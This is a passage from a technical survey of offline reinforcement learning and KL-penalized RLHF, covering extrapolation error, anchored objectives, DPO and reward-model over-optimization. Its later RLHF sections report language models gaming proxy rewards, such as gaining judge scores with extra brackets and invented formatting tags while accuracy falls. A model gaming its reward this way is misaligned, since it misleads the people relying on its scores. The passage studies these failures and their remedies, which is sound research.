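Faynt's reinforcement learning used only Fox, one of the game's 26 characters, but the agent also played well with the others. Across all 26, it won nearly all its games when both sides used the same character and about 80 percent when they used different ones. The KL penalty may have preserved what the clone knew about the other characters, or what the agent learned with Fox may have carried over to them. Training a version without the penalty would help to separate these explanations, but Janati and colleagues didn't do this.

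## Offline learning from a fixed set of demonstrations

Robots and medical systems often can't practice as freely as game-playing agents, because an untrained policy may break something or hurt someone. Offline reinforcement learning improves a policy using only logged data. Each record holds a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation. The behavior policy is whatever produced the logged actions, whether a person, a program or both.

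Offline learning needs an anchor even when human-like behavior isn't a goal. The data contain only the outcomes of actions the demonstrators took, so they can't support estimates for a policy that behaves very differently.

### How one wrong estimate spreads

Most offline methods train a value network, Q(s, a), to estimate the total future reward after action a in situation s. Training moves the estimate toward this target:

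r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action the policy would take there, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. Researchers call this bootstrapping because the network learns from its own estimates.

If nobody took action a′ in a similar situation, the network still outputs a number for it, but the data don't support that number. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) called the resulting mistakes "extrapolation error" in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*.

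Suppose a robot is in situation A, and γ is 0.9. The data contain two actions in A. One finishes the task for a reward of 0.7, and the other leads to situation B with no immediate reward. In B, the only recorded action finishes the task for a reward of 0.6. Three other actions in B never appear in the data. Each would earn 0.4, but the network estimates their values at −0.2, 0.4 and 1.0.

Those three estimates are right on average, but the policy picks the highest, so it values B at 1.0. Bootstrapping then values the move from A to B at 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.90, which looks better than the certain 0.7. A robot that follows this policy earns 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 on average. The error in B's value therefore leads the policy to choose the worse action in A, even though both actions were in the data.

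The errors can also compound. Suppose a recorded action leaves the robot in the same state, and the network rates some unseen action there 20 percent higher than the recorded one. With a discount factor of 0.9, each round of bootstrapping multiplies the old estimate by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so the estimate grows without limit.

An agent that can practice would try the overrated action, receive 0.4 and lower its estimate. An offline agent never finds out.

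Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated one-legged robot. One agent practiced while a second learned from the first agent's records. Both used the same algorithm and the same data, but the second did much worse in every trial. Learning from a million steps of expert behavior failed too, because the agent soon preferred actions the expert had never taken, and its value estimates diverged.

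### Restricting the choice of actions, or penalizing it

Their remedy, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), lets the policy choose only among actions that resemble recorded ones:

1. A generative model that imitates the behavior policy proposes n actions.
2. A second network adjusts each proposal by at most Φ to raise its estimated value.
3. The policy takes the adjusted proposal with the highest Q.

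BCQ uses the same procedure to choose a′ during training. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ is behavioral cloning, and as both grow it approaches ordinary Q-learning. An action with a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the model appears among ten unadjusted proposals only about 1 percent of the time. BCQ also trains two value networks and gives more weight to the lower estimate, which penalizes situations where they disagree.

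In the example, BCQ would value B at 0.6 and take the 0.7 in A. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a simple version, which stores a separate value for every situation and action, does at least as well as the behavior policy starting from any recorded situation. The proof requires each action to have a predictable result and doesn't cover neural networks. In experiments, the neural version matched or beat the behavior policy on every task. It did far better than the recorded behavior when the expert had acted randomly 30 percent of the time.

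Behavior-regularized actor-critic (BRAC) replaces the restriction with a penalty. Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it can apply the penalty in two places. The policy maximizes Q(s, a) − λ · D(π, τ), where τ is the behavior policy and D is a divergence such as KL. The value network's target becomes:

r + γ · [Q(s′, a′) − λ · D(π, τ)]

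The penalty in the target lowers the value of reaching situations where the policy would do something unusual. In tests of BRAC with KL and two other measures of divergence, none was consistently best. BEAR, another 2019 method, also limits the policy's divergence from the data.

### Advantage weighting and the anchored optimum

It is also possible to aim for the anchored optimum without building a clone. With Q in place of the reward, that optimum makes π*(a) proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(s, a)/λ). Suppose we train a network π to match π* by minimizing KL(π*‖π). Only one part of this divergence depends on π, so we need to maximize:

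Σₐ π*(a) · log π(a)

Substituting the formula for π* gives, up to a constant factor in each situation:

Σₐ τ(a) · exp(Q(s, a)/λ) · log π(a)

Recorded actions already occur with frequency τ(a), so we can estimate this sum by averaging over the data. We can also subtract V(s), the average value of the situation, from Q. This multiplies every weight in that situation by the same number and leaves the best policy there unchanged. Training therefore maximizes the average, over recorded actions, of:

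exp( [Q(s, a) − V(s)] / λ ) · log π(a)

The difference Q − V is the action's advantage. The formula is behavioral cloning with more weight on actions that turned out better than average. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) and advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC) train policies this way.

Advantage weighting can make little use of most of the data. In the earlier worked example, people chose the best action only 1 percent of the time, so a thousand recorded choices would include it about ten times. At λ = 0.1, those ten would carry 83 percent of the total weight. Partly for this reason, Park, Li and Levine (2025), in *Flow Q-Learning*, call advantage weighting one of the least effective ways to turn value estimates into a policy.

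Two popular alternatives change how values are learned instead. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) trains the value network to give cautious estimates for actions outside the data. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns values from recorded actions alone, so it doesn't have to evaluate unseen ones. The difference from anchoring is partly just a difference in form, since Park and colleagues classify CQL's caution as a penalty on a different measure of divergence from the data.

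### TD3+BC: an anchor in one line of code

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the smallest change that would make an ordinary algorithm work offline. They started with TD3, whose policy outputs a single action π(s), and added a squared-error term. TD3+BC maximizes the average of:

w · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

Here a is the recorded action. The squared error is a standard cloning loss, equivalent to a log-likelihood if actions follow a bell curve of fixed width around π(s). The weight w is 2.5 divided by the average size of Q, so rescaling the rewards doesn't change the balance between the value and cloning terms, unlike with a fixed λ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that TD3 also helps by using the lower of two value estimates, which reduces overestimation before the cloning term acts.

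On 15 datasets from simulated walking robots, TD3+BC's scores totaled 979. Fisher-BRC, a much more complicated method, totaled 975. CQL totaled 764, and cloning totaled 595. TD3+BC trained in 39 minutes, while Fisher-BRC and CQL took between two and just over four hours. Without the cloning term, TD3 did badly on nearly all the datasets.

Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues introduced ReBRAC, which adds a squared-error penalty to the value target as well and sets its strength separately. ReBRAC also uses deeper networks, larger batches on some tasks, and a normalization step that other researchers had found to limit extreme value estimates.

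### Results with human and machine-made data

Most of these comparisons use the D4RL benchmark (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), which scales scores so that random behavior gets 0 and an expert gets about 100.

Much of D4RL contains no human behavior. Trained policies and hand-written planners produced the data for its walking robots and mazes, and its "human" traffic data come from the Intelligent Driver Model. People demonstrated tasks for a kitchen robot and for a simulated robotic hand that twirls a pen, opens a door, hammers a nail or moves a ball. Each hand task has 25 human demonstrations and a much larger "expert" set from a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

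Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022), in *CORL*, tested many methods on the same data, mostly with their original settings:

| Source of data | Cloning | TD3+BC | AWAC | CQL | IQL | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: pen | 71.0 | −3.9 | 76.7 | 13.7 | 78.5 | 103.2 |
| People: door, hammer and ball | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Expert program: all four hand tasks | 112.3 | 30.9 | 125.3 | −0.4 | 117.4 | 124.9 |
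| Programs: walking robots | 50.4 | 76.5 | 79.4 | 78.3 | 81.6 | 89.7 |
| Programs: mazes | 17.2 | 19.3 | 18.6 | 50.7 | 57.2 | 78.4 |

ReBRAC ranks first or nearly first in every row except the second, where every method fails. It outperforms TD3+BC by a large margin, although both are simple anchored methods.

Much of that gap comes from tuning. When the ReBRAC researchers tuned TD3+BC as carefully as their own method, TD3+BC scored 81.8 instead of −3.9 on the human pen data and averaged about 114 instead of 31 on the expert hand data. Even plain cloning's score depends on the implementation. Fu and colleagues reported 34.4 on the human pen data, less than half the score in the table.

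In those first D4RL results, anchored methods often did worse than cloning on human data. On the human pen data, BCQ beat cloning with a score of 68.9, but AWR (12.3), the better version of BRAC (8.1) and BEAR (−1.0) all scored below it. On the expert pen data, BCQ, AWR and BEAR all beat cloning. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) later improved on BEAR on all the human hand data by accounting for the uncertainty of value estimates.

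The amount of data may explain much of the difference between human and machine sources. The human pen data contain 5,000 steps, and the expert pen data contain 500,000. D4RL therefore can't show whether human behavior is intrinsically harder to learn from.

The tuned scores also overstate how well offline learning works. Researchers chose the anchor strength by running candidate policies in the simulator, which is the kind of trial offline learning is meant to avoid. A hospital or factory with only its records might choose a much worse anchor strength. Fu and colleagues had proposed tuning on some tasks and testing on others to limit this problem.

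Average scores also hide occasional failures. Fujimoto and Gu found that an offline policy's worst score in ten episodes was often far below its average, even though the same algorithm produced consistent policies when it could interact with the environment during training.

### When plain cloning is enough

Cloning doesn't estimate values, so it avoids extrapolation error. In the *CORL* tests, it scored within 7 points of ReBRAC on the expert data for the door, hammer and ball tasks. Fujimoto and colleagues also found that cloning beat BCQ on pure expert data.

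*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) explains this by bounding how far each approach falls short of the best policy. If the data come from a perfect expert and the task has no helpful structure, no offline method can guarantee better results than cloning. The remaining errors occur in situations the data don't cover, where the recorded rewards don't help either.

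People rarely act perfectly at every step, and cloning copies their mistakes however much data it has. The bound for cloning contains a term that doesn't shrink with more data, whereas the bound for a cautious offline method shrinks toward zero.

Even with near-perfect data, offline reinforcement learning can have an advantage over cloning if the reward is sparse or only a few decisions matter. In a maze, for instance, a robot can correct a small mistake in a corridor, but a wrong turn at a junction may make it fail the whole episode. Value estimates can be used to identify the junctions, while cloning weights every recorded step equally.

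The practical evidence is mixed. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) tested six methods on eight robot tasks. Kumar and colleagues count it among the studies that favor cloning, either from all the records or from only the best ones.

Selecting the best demonstrations helps only if there are plenty of them. In the *CORL* tests, cloning the best tenth of the data instead of all of it raised the average score for walking robots from 50 to 69. On the human pen data, it lowered the score from 71 to 27, probably because a tenth of 25 demonstrations is only two or three.

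### Flow Q-Learning: an anchor that keeps alternatives separate

A squared-error anchor works badly when people solve a problem in different ways. If half the demonstrators steer left around an obstacle (−1) and half steer right (+1), the action with the smallest squared error is 0, which steers straight into the obstacle.

Flow models can represent both choices. A flow policy starts with random noise z and moves it in small steps until it becomes an action, so different noise samples can lead to going left or right. Training mixes noise with a recorded action and teaches a network to predict the direction from the noise to the action. Diffusion models work similarly but add randomness along the way.

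A flow policy is hard to improve directly, because the learning signal must pass back through every step. Flow Q-Learning avoids this by training the flow model only as a clone. A second policy, μ, turns noise into an action in one step and maximizes:

Q(s, μ(s, z)) − α · ‖μ(s, z) − clone(s, z)‖²

Both policies receive the same noise, so μ can improve the left-hand and right-hand routes separately. The coefficient α is the anchor strength.

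This penalty measures the distance between actions instead of comparing their probabilities. A robot that moves its hand to a point a millimeter from a demonstrated position receives only a small penalty, even if the clone assigns that exact point a very low probability. The penalty also stays finite for actions with zero probability under the clone, so a large enough value estimate can still outweigh it.

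Park and colleagues considered D4RL saturated by 2025 and ran most of their tests on OGBench, a harder set of simulated robot tasks. These are average scores over 50 tasks:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Flow Q-Learning | 44 |
| ReBRAC | 31 |
| Flow clone, choosing the best of several samples | 30 |
| Flow policy, trained through every step | 29 |
| Flow policy with advantage weighting | 16 |
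| Plain cloning without a flow model | 3 |

The four flow methods differ mainly in how they use the value estimates, so a more expressive clone doesn't help much by itself. Flow Q-Learning wasn't always best. ReBRAC scored 26 to its 9 in the largest mazes, and averaged 59 to its 52 on D4RL's twelve hand-manipulation datasets, four of which contain human demonstrations. Park and colleagues also had to tune Flow Q-Learning's α for each environment.

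Newer work keeps the anchor and changes how the policy generates actions. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy to map noise directly to the final action. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) retains a KL penalty toward the behavior policy and steers a flow policy while it acts. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls Flow Q-Learning's cloned policy an "expressive prior", which is the role τ plays in the anchored objective.

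### Overconfident clones and the start of practice

Once a policy can interact with its environment, its value estimates can be tested against actual outcomes, which weakens the original reason for keeping it close to the imitation policy. But interaction also takes the policy into situations that the demonstrations don't cover, where the imitation policy may be unreliable.

The clone may also have a very narrow spread of actions in situations that the demonstrations don't cover. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues) shows that too narrow a spread can ruin reinforcement learning anchored to the clone. The paper attributes the narrow spread to the clone's own training, which doesn't require a network to be uncertain where it has no data. In the door-opening task, the spread was small near the demonstrations and almost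 zero far from them.

If π and τ are bell curves with spreads σ_π and σ_τ and their centers are a distance d apart, the divergence is:

KL(π‖τ) = log(σ_τ/σ_π) + (σ_π² + d²)/(2σ_τ²) − 1/2

Suppose d and σ_π are both 0.3. If σ_τ is also 0.3, the divergence is 0.5 nats. If σ_τ shrinks to 0.03, the divergence rises to about 97 nats, and the pull toward the clone's average action becomes a hundred times stronger. The penalty then outweighs the reward and moves the policy toward an action that no demonstration supports.

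Rudner and colleagues replaced the neural clone with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions spread more widely the farther an input is from its data. They gave every anchor the same average actions to isolate the effect of the spread. Those actions alone opened the door about 80 percent of the time. Training with the Gaussian process's spread raised success to nearly 100 percent. When the spread came from groups of neural networks or other common uncertainty methods, success never passed 20 percent and eventually fell.

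All the failing anchors already had a minimum spread, which limits the size of the penalty. But the clone's bad predictions far from the data still affect the policy as strongly as its good ones nearby. The spread has to widen where the clone lacks data, though putting too much probability on strange actions would remove the anchor's protection against a faulty reward.

The repaired method needed 25 demonstrations and 100,000 steps of practice to open the door 90 percent of the time. Offline methods scored close to zero with 25 human demonstrations of the same task, so practice can supply much of what a small dataset lacks. But the Gaussian process slows down as the data grow. With 15,000 recorded steps from a simulated running robot, each round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12.

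Flow Q-Learning's distance penalty can't explode in this way. A difference of 0.3 adds 0.09 · α to the penalty, however confident the clone is. The penalty can still pull the policy toward a bad guess by the clone.

When practice begins, Flow Q-Learning adds the new experience to its data and keeps training with the same objective. On 15 tasks, this gave better overall results than earlier offline methods and two methods designed to learn from both data and practice. But the clone that serves as the anchor also keeps training on the growing data, so it increasingly imitates the agent itself. The policy can therefore gradually drift away from the original behavior, even though the anchor strength stays the same. *Expert-Guided Online Reinforcement Learning for Stable and Sample-Efficient Control of Dynamical Systems* (2025) instead uses a flow clone of expert trajectories as the anchor during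 practice.

Robot researchers can also freeze the anchor and choose where it applies. In *EvoHIL*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of robot arm on six tasks, including inserting a USB plug, while a person corrected mistakes and confirmed successes. They then adapted the policy to new lighting by replaying its recorded experience with altered images.

During this adaptation, two penalties keep the policy's flow model and its value estimates close to frozen copies from the start of the phase. Both penalties apply only to demonstrations and human corrections, so the policy can change what it does after its own failures while staying close to its earlier behavior where a person showed it what to do. The frozen copies had already gone through reinforcement learning, so they are not pure models of human behavior. The full system had the highest success rates under the lighting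 changes tested, but it also included a new reward model and a new way of generating actions, so the result can't be attributed to the anchors alone.

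## Language models trained on human preferences with a KL penalty

No simple program can check whether a chatbot's answer is helpful, the way one can check whether a Minecraft player has a diamond. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers instead train a reward model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, then use reinforcement learning to raise the score it gives the language model's responses. The reward model is a proxy learned from a limited number of human choices, so the anchor's main purpose here is to limit how far the optimizer can exploit it.

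### How closely a language model imitates people

A language model is a policy whose situation is the text so far and whose action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Pretraining is behavioral cloning because it raises the probability of whichever token came next in a huge collection of mostly human writing.

A pretrained language model imitates people who were writing web pages, not answering requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. They therefore hired 40 contractors, collected demonstrations of good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and trained the model further to imitate those responses. Most RLHF uses an instruction-tuned model of this kind as its anchor, so the anchor imitates a small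 group of people playing the part of an assistant as well as the much larger group who wrote the web pages.

The description is loose in other ways too. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, sharpened their anchor's probabilities before using it, so it favored common continuations more than human writers do. A clone can also imitate how people write without being as accurate. The researchers trained a model on human-written summaries and checked 30 of its summaries of Reddit posts. Only 8 were fully supported by the post, and the model often swapped names or merged separate events.

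### From melodies to chatbots

The use of this penalty in language models came from earlier work on music generation. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note in a melody. The network's melodies were dull, and 63 percent of its notes belonged to excessively repeated runs. They then wrote rewards based on rules of composition, kept a frozen copy of the network as τ, and trained a new policy π with a penalty on KL(π‖τ). Excessive repetition almost disappeared, and listeners rated the new melodies as significantly more pleasing.

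They wanted the penalty because their rules only partly described good music. A policy trained on the rules alone ended up playing notes to which the frozen network gave a typical probability of 0.026, the same as choosing at random among the 38 available actions.

A second experiment, on designing drug-like molecules, showed a limit of the method. The model learned to score well by repeating a single nitrogen symbol or writing a long chain of carbon atoms, and Jaques and colleagues had to add penalties for this to the reward itself. Carbon is very common in the training molecules, so the anchor probably did little to discourage adding another carbon atom.

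Ziegler and colleagues replaced the hand-written rules with human judgments. Labelers read an excerpt from a novel and chose the happiest, or the most vividly descriptive, of four continuations. In 86 to 88 percent of comparisons, people preferred the continuations of a model trained on 5,000 such choices to those of the original model. The labelers judged only style, and the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the story coherent and on topic. Without the penalty, a model trained on an automatic sentiment score wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

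Runs with the same λ sometimes ended at quite different distances from the anchor, so in some experiments the program adjusted λ during training. It raised λ when the KL was above a target and lowered it when the KL was below, by at most 2 percent per update. This makes the penalty behave much like a KL budget. The targets were 10 nats for happy continuations and 6 for descriptive ones.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using about 65,000 human comparisons. People preferred summaries from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times the size trained only by imitation. The researchers used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep its outputs similar to those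 the reward model was trained on. The second reason also motivates anchoring in offline learning, where value estimates are unreliable for actions outside the data.

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to instructions of every kind, producing the InstructGPT models. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, despite the penalty. The likely reason, as in NetHack, is that a penalty computed on the policy's own responses only indirectly protects skills those responses don't use. Mixing in updates that raise the probability of the original pretraining text greatly reduced these declines.

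### The training loop

Before reinforcement learning begins, developers fit the reward model to human choices between pairs of responses. It usually assumes that the probability of preferring the first response is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A response that scores one point higher should win 73 percent of the time. Training then repeats four steps, which *OpenRLHF* (2024) and *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describe in nearly identical terms:

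1. **Sample.** The current policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. **Score.** The reward model gives each complete response a single number.
3. **Penalize.** The frozen anchor computes the probability it would have given each token. The program subtracts λ · log(π/τ) from the reward for that token.
4. **Update.** PPO uses these rewards to adjust the policy.

Suppose a response has three tokens. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, and the anchor gives them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The log ratios are 0.69, 0 and 0.41, which add up to 1.10. At λ = 0.1, the penalty lowers the response's score by 0.11. A token earns a small bonus instead if the policy gives it a lower probability than the anchor does, but over many samples the log ratios average out to the KL divergence.

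The token penalties add up to the log ratio for the whole response, so the exact solution from the start of this report applies with whole responses as actions. At λ = 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, even though people would prefer it only 73 percent of the time. The optimal policy therefore turns mild preferences into near certainties. Real training stops well short of the optimum. In one task where Ziegler and colleagues could estimate it, their policy was still significantly below it after two million samples.

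### The same objective without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model and the sampling. As Wang (2025) explains in *APO*, it follows from the closed-form solution of the anchored objective. Rearranged to give the reward of a response y, that solution becomes:

r(y) = λ · log( π*(y) / τ(y) ) + λ · log Z

The rescaling constant Z is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. The probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ becomes:

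σ( λ · log[ π(y₁)/τ(y₁) ] − λ · log[ π(y₂)/τ(y₂) ] )

DPO adjusts π until these probabilities fit the recorded human choices. The formula still includes the anchor and λ, but it uses only responses in the data, so it doesn't measure how far the policy has moved from the anchor on other responses.

### What happens as the penalty weakens

Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different λ, and asked labelers to compare their summaries with human-written ones. The policies that stayed fairly close to the anchor improved. As policies moved farther from it, the reward model's scores kept rising but people liked the summaries less, and eventually the scores became anti-correlated with human preference.

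Tests of their later reward models showed errors that a policy might exploit. Some of the posts came from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people do not ask for advice. About two-thirds of the time, the smaller reward model still preferred a summary with "What should I do?" added to the end. Both reward models also undervalued edits that improved a summary by shortening it.

Measuring over-optimization precisely would take an enormous number of human judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used the judgments of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to predict its labels. They then optimized policies against a proxy and recorded the gold score throughout.

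They optimized with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence from the original model is then log n − (n − 1)/n, about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed these curves:

| Method | Gold score | Gold score peaks at | Gains are gone at |
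|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d · (a − b · d) | d = a / (2b) | 4 times the KL at the peak |
| Reinforcement learning | d · (a − b · log d) | d = exp(a/b − 1) | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

The last two columns follow from the formulas. The coefficient a describes how quickly optimization helps at first, and b how strongly it hurts later. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the anchor.

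Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked at a larger KL and reached a higher value. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

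If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise of equal variance, the gold score would rise half as much as the proxy score and would never fall. The curves show it falling, so either the noise is of another kind, such as heavy-tailed noise, or the proxy is inaccurate on responses unlike its training data. Gao and colleagues think the second explanation is mainly responsible. For instance, a proxy may learn to score longer answers higher because longer answers were always better in its training data.

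Methods without a separate reward model also over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard to evaluate DPO and similar methods, and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the methods' win rates well. Correcting for length in the objective didn't stop over-optimization and may have made it worse.

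### The penalty as early stopping

In most of these experiments, Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero. When they varied it, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty acted like early stopping. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score, presumably because it discourages changes to the policy that don't increase that score, but it did not measurably raise the gold score.

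This counts against the hope that the penalty steers a policy toward better behavior. It weakens the case for limiting distance less, because once a policy is past the peak, stopping is better than continuing. But the proxy score keeps rising through the peak, so choosing either λ or a stopping point requires an independent measure of quality.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO's own limit on step size also slowed the policy's movement away from the anchor in all of these runs. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimization than the explicit penalty, and they couldn't explain why. The gold model also stands in for real labelers, who can be mistaken about what they want or about what a response does, so the experiment leaves out that source of error.

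KL is also a poor way to compare optimization methods. Reinforcement learning moved much farther from the anchor than best-of-n did for the same improvement, and Stiennon and colleagues had found the same with human judges. Changes that affect neither reward can increase a policy's KL, while a small, targeted change can alter its behavior substantially. A limit of 10 nats therefore doesn't constrain two algorithms equally.

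The safe distance also depends on the data used to train the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) argues that earlier work mostly took the proxy as given and did not examine how much divergence a particular set of preference data can support. It treats the amount of preference data and the allowed divergence as separate budgets.

### What the anchor costs

The penalty applies to every departure from the anchor, including useful ones, so learning is slower. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured this on grade-school mathematics, where a program could check the final answers. The penalty lowered a small model's accuracy from 52 to 44 percent. Some developers now train without a penalty on tasks like this.

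The policy also inherits the anchor's faults. One version of the melody system multiplied its own probabilities by the frozen network's, and its melodies kept some of that network's tendency to repeat notes. Language models can inherit more serious errors. When Ziegler and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a model trained to imitate human summaries, only 11 of 30 summaries were accurate, compared with 8 before reinforcement learning. When they started from the pretrained model instead, 26 of 30 were accurate, because the policy learned to copy whole sentences from the post. The copying was also a fault, which the labelers had rewarded.

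The cause of lost variety is harder to identify. Wang describes reverse-KL training as mode-seeking, meaning it concentrates on a few high-reward kinds of response and may end up producing only those.

The anchored objective only partly causes this. Training to match π* with forward KL would reach the same optimum. If two responses have equal rewards, π* keeps them in the anchor's proportions. But if they are equally likely under the anchor and one scores 0.2 points higher, then at λ = 0.05 π* makes it about 55 times as likely as the other. A small λ combined with trivial differences in reward is enough to remove most of the variety, even when optimization succeeds.

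The objective doesn't create variety either. If the anchor makes one correct answer 99 times as likely as another equally good one, the ratio stays 99 to 1 for every λ.

The direction of KL can still matter before training reaches its optimum. Wang trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a range of divergences between forward and reverse KL. Those close to reverse KL consistently made the outputs collapse without clearly raising the reward. Wang suspects that the target was already sharply peaked on the few correct responses, which would again depend on the rewards and λ. These experiments used the previous version of the policy as the anchor, so they don't test anchoring to a fixed model of human writing.

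### Errors in estimating the penalty

Nobody can add up the KL divergence over every possible response, so training programs estimate it from the responses they sample. Write w for τ/π, the anchor's probability for the sampled response divided by the policy's. Two common estimates are:

- −log w
- w − 1 − log w

Both estimates are correct on average. Suppose the anchor chooses between two responses with equal probability and the policy chooses the first 90 percent of the time. The first estimate is 0.59 for the first response and −1.61 for the other, while the second estimate is 0.14 and 2.39. Weighted by how often the policy chooses each response, both average 0.37 nats, the true divergence. The second estimate is never negative, which makes it attractive for monitoring.

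A correct estimate of the divergence doesn't guarantee a correct update. Subtracting λ times the first estimate from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues did, pushes the policy in the right direction on average. If a program instead adds the estimate to its training loss and differentiates it for the sampled responses, the gradient omits the effect of changing the policy on which responses it samples.

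For the first estimate, the derivative is the derivative of log π, which always averages to zero under π, so the penalty has no effect on average. For the second, the remaining term is −w times the derivative of log π. Weighting a quantity by w and averaging it under π gives its average under τ, so the program applies the gradient of the forward KL, KL(τ‖π), even though it reports the reverse KL.

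This can remove much of the protection against strange behavior. Suppose the anchor gives an exploit a probability of one in a billion and the policy already uses it half the time. The reverse KL rises at a rate of about 20.7 nats per unit of probability added to the exploit. The forward KL rises at a rate of about 2, however unlikely the exploit is under the anchor. A developer watching a correct KL estimate would not notice that the penalty on the exploit was only about a tenth as strong as intended.

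### Replacing the penalty with gradient regularization

Ackermann and colleagues propose to stop limiting distance from the anchor and instead steer training toward regions where the proxy reward is more likely to be accurate. Let J be the policy's average proxy reward. Their method, gradient regularization, maximizes:

J − γ · ‖∇J‖²

Here ∇J is the gradient of J with respect to the network's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the regularization. The penalty is large where a small change to the parameters would change the reward a lot, so it favors broad plateaus over sharp peaks.

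They argue that penalizing the gradient leads training to flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the reward. At such a maximum, the policy rarely produces two similar responses with very different proxy rewards. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, each such pair is evidence that the proxy is wrong, so producing fewer of them removes one source of error.

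In practice, the program computes the gradient, moves the parameters a small step along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference. Both gradients use the same sampled responses, so the second one adds little time. In one experiment, the update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

The researchers tuned the strength of each method separately. The first three rows of the table show how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred a model's response to a reference response. The other rows show accuracy on grade-school mathematics.

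| Task and model size | Before training | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics with a rule-based check, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics with a rule-based check, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
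| Mathematics with a language model as judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics with a language model as judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Gradient regularization comes first in every row. The most dramatic failure is in the last row, where the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 percent without regularization. In the same setup with the smaller model, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy fell, because the model had learned to raise its scores with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The size of the gradient also increased when this began, as the theory predicts.

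Ackermann and colleagues state several limits. Their proof assumes continuous actions that follow a bell curve, whereas language models choose among discrete tokens. It also needs a measure of similarity under which similar responses have similar true quality, but in mathematics changing a single digit can make an answer wrong. Most importantly, a proxy could have a broad plateau where it is wrong. Gradient regularization might lead the policy there, and the small gradient would wrongly suggest that the proxy was reliable. They did not observe this, but their models had at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading chatbots.

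The method also replaces only part of what the anchor does. It discourages some kinds of exploitation but doesn't use human behavior as a reference, so any human style in the result has to come from the starting model and the reward.

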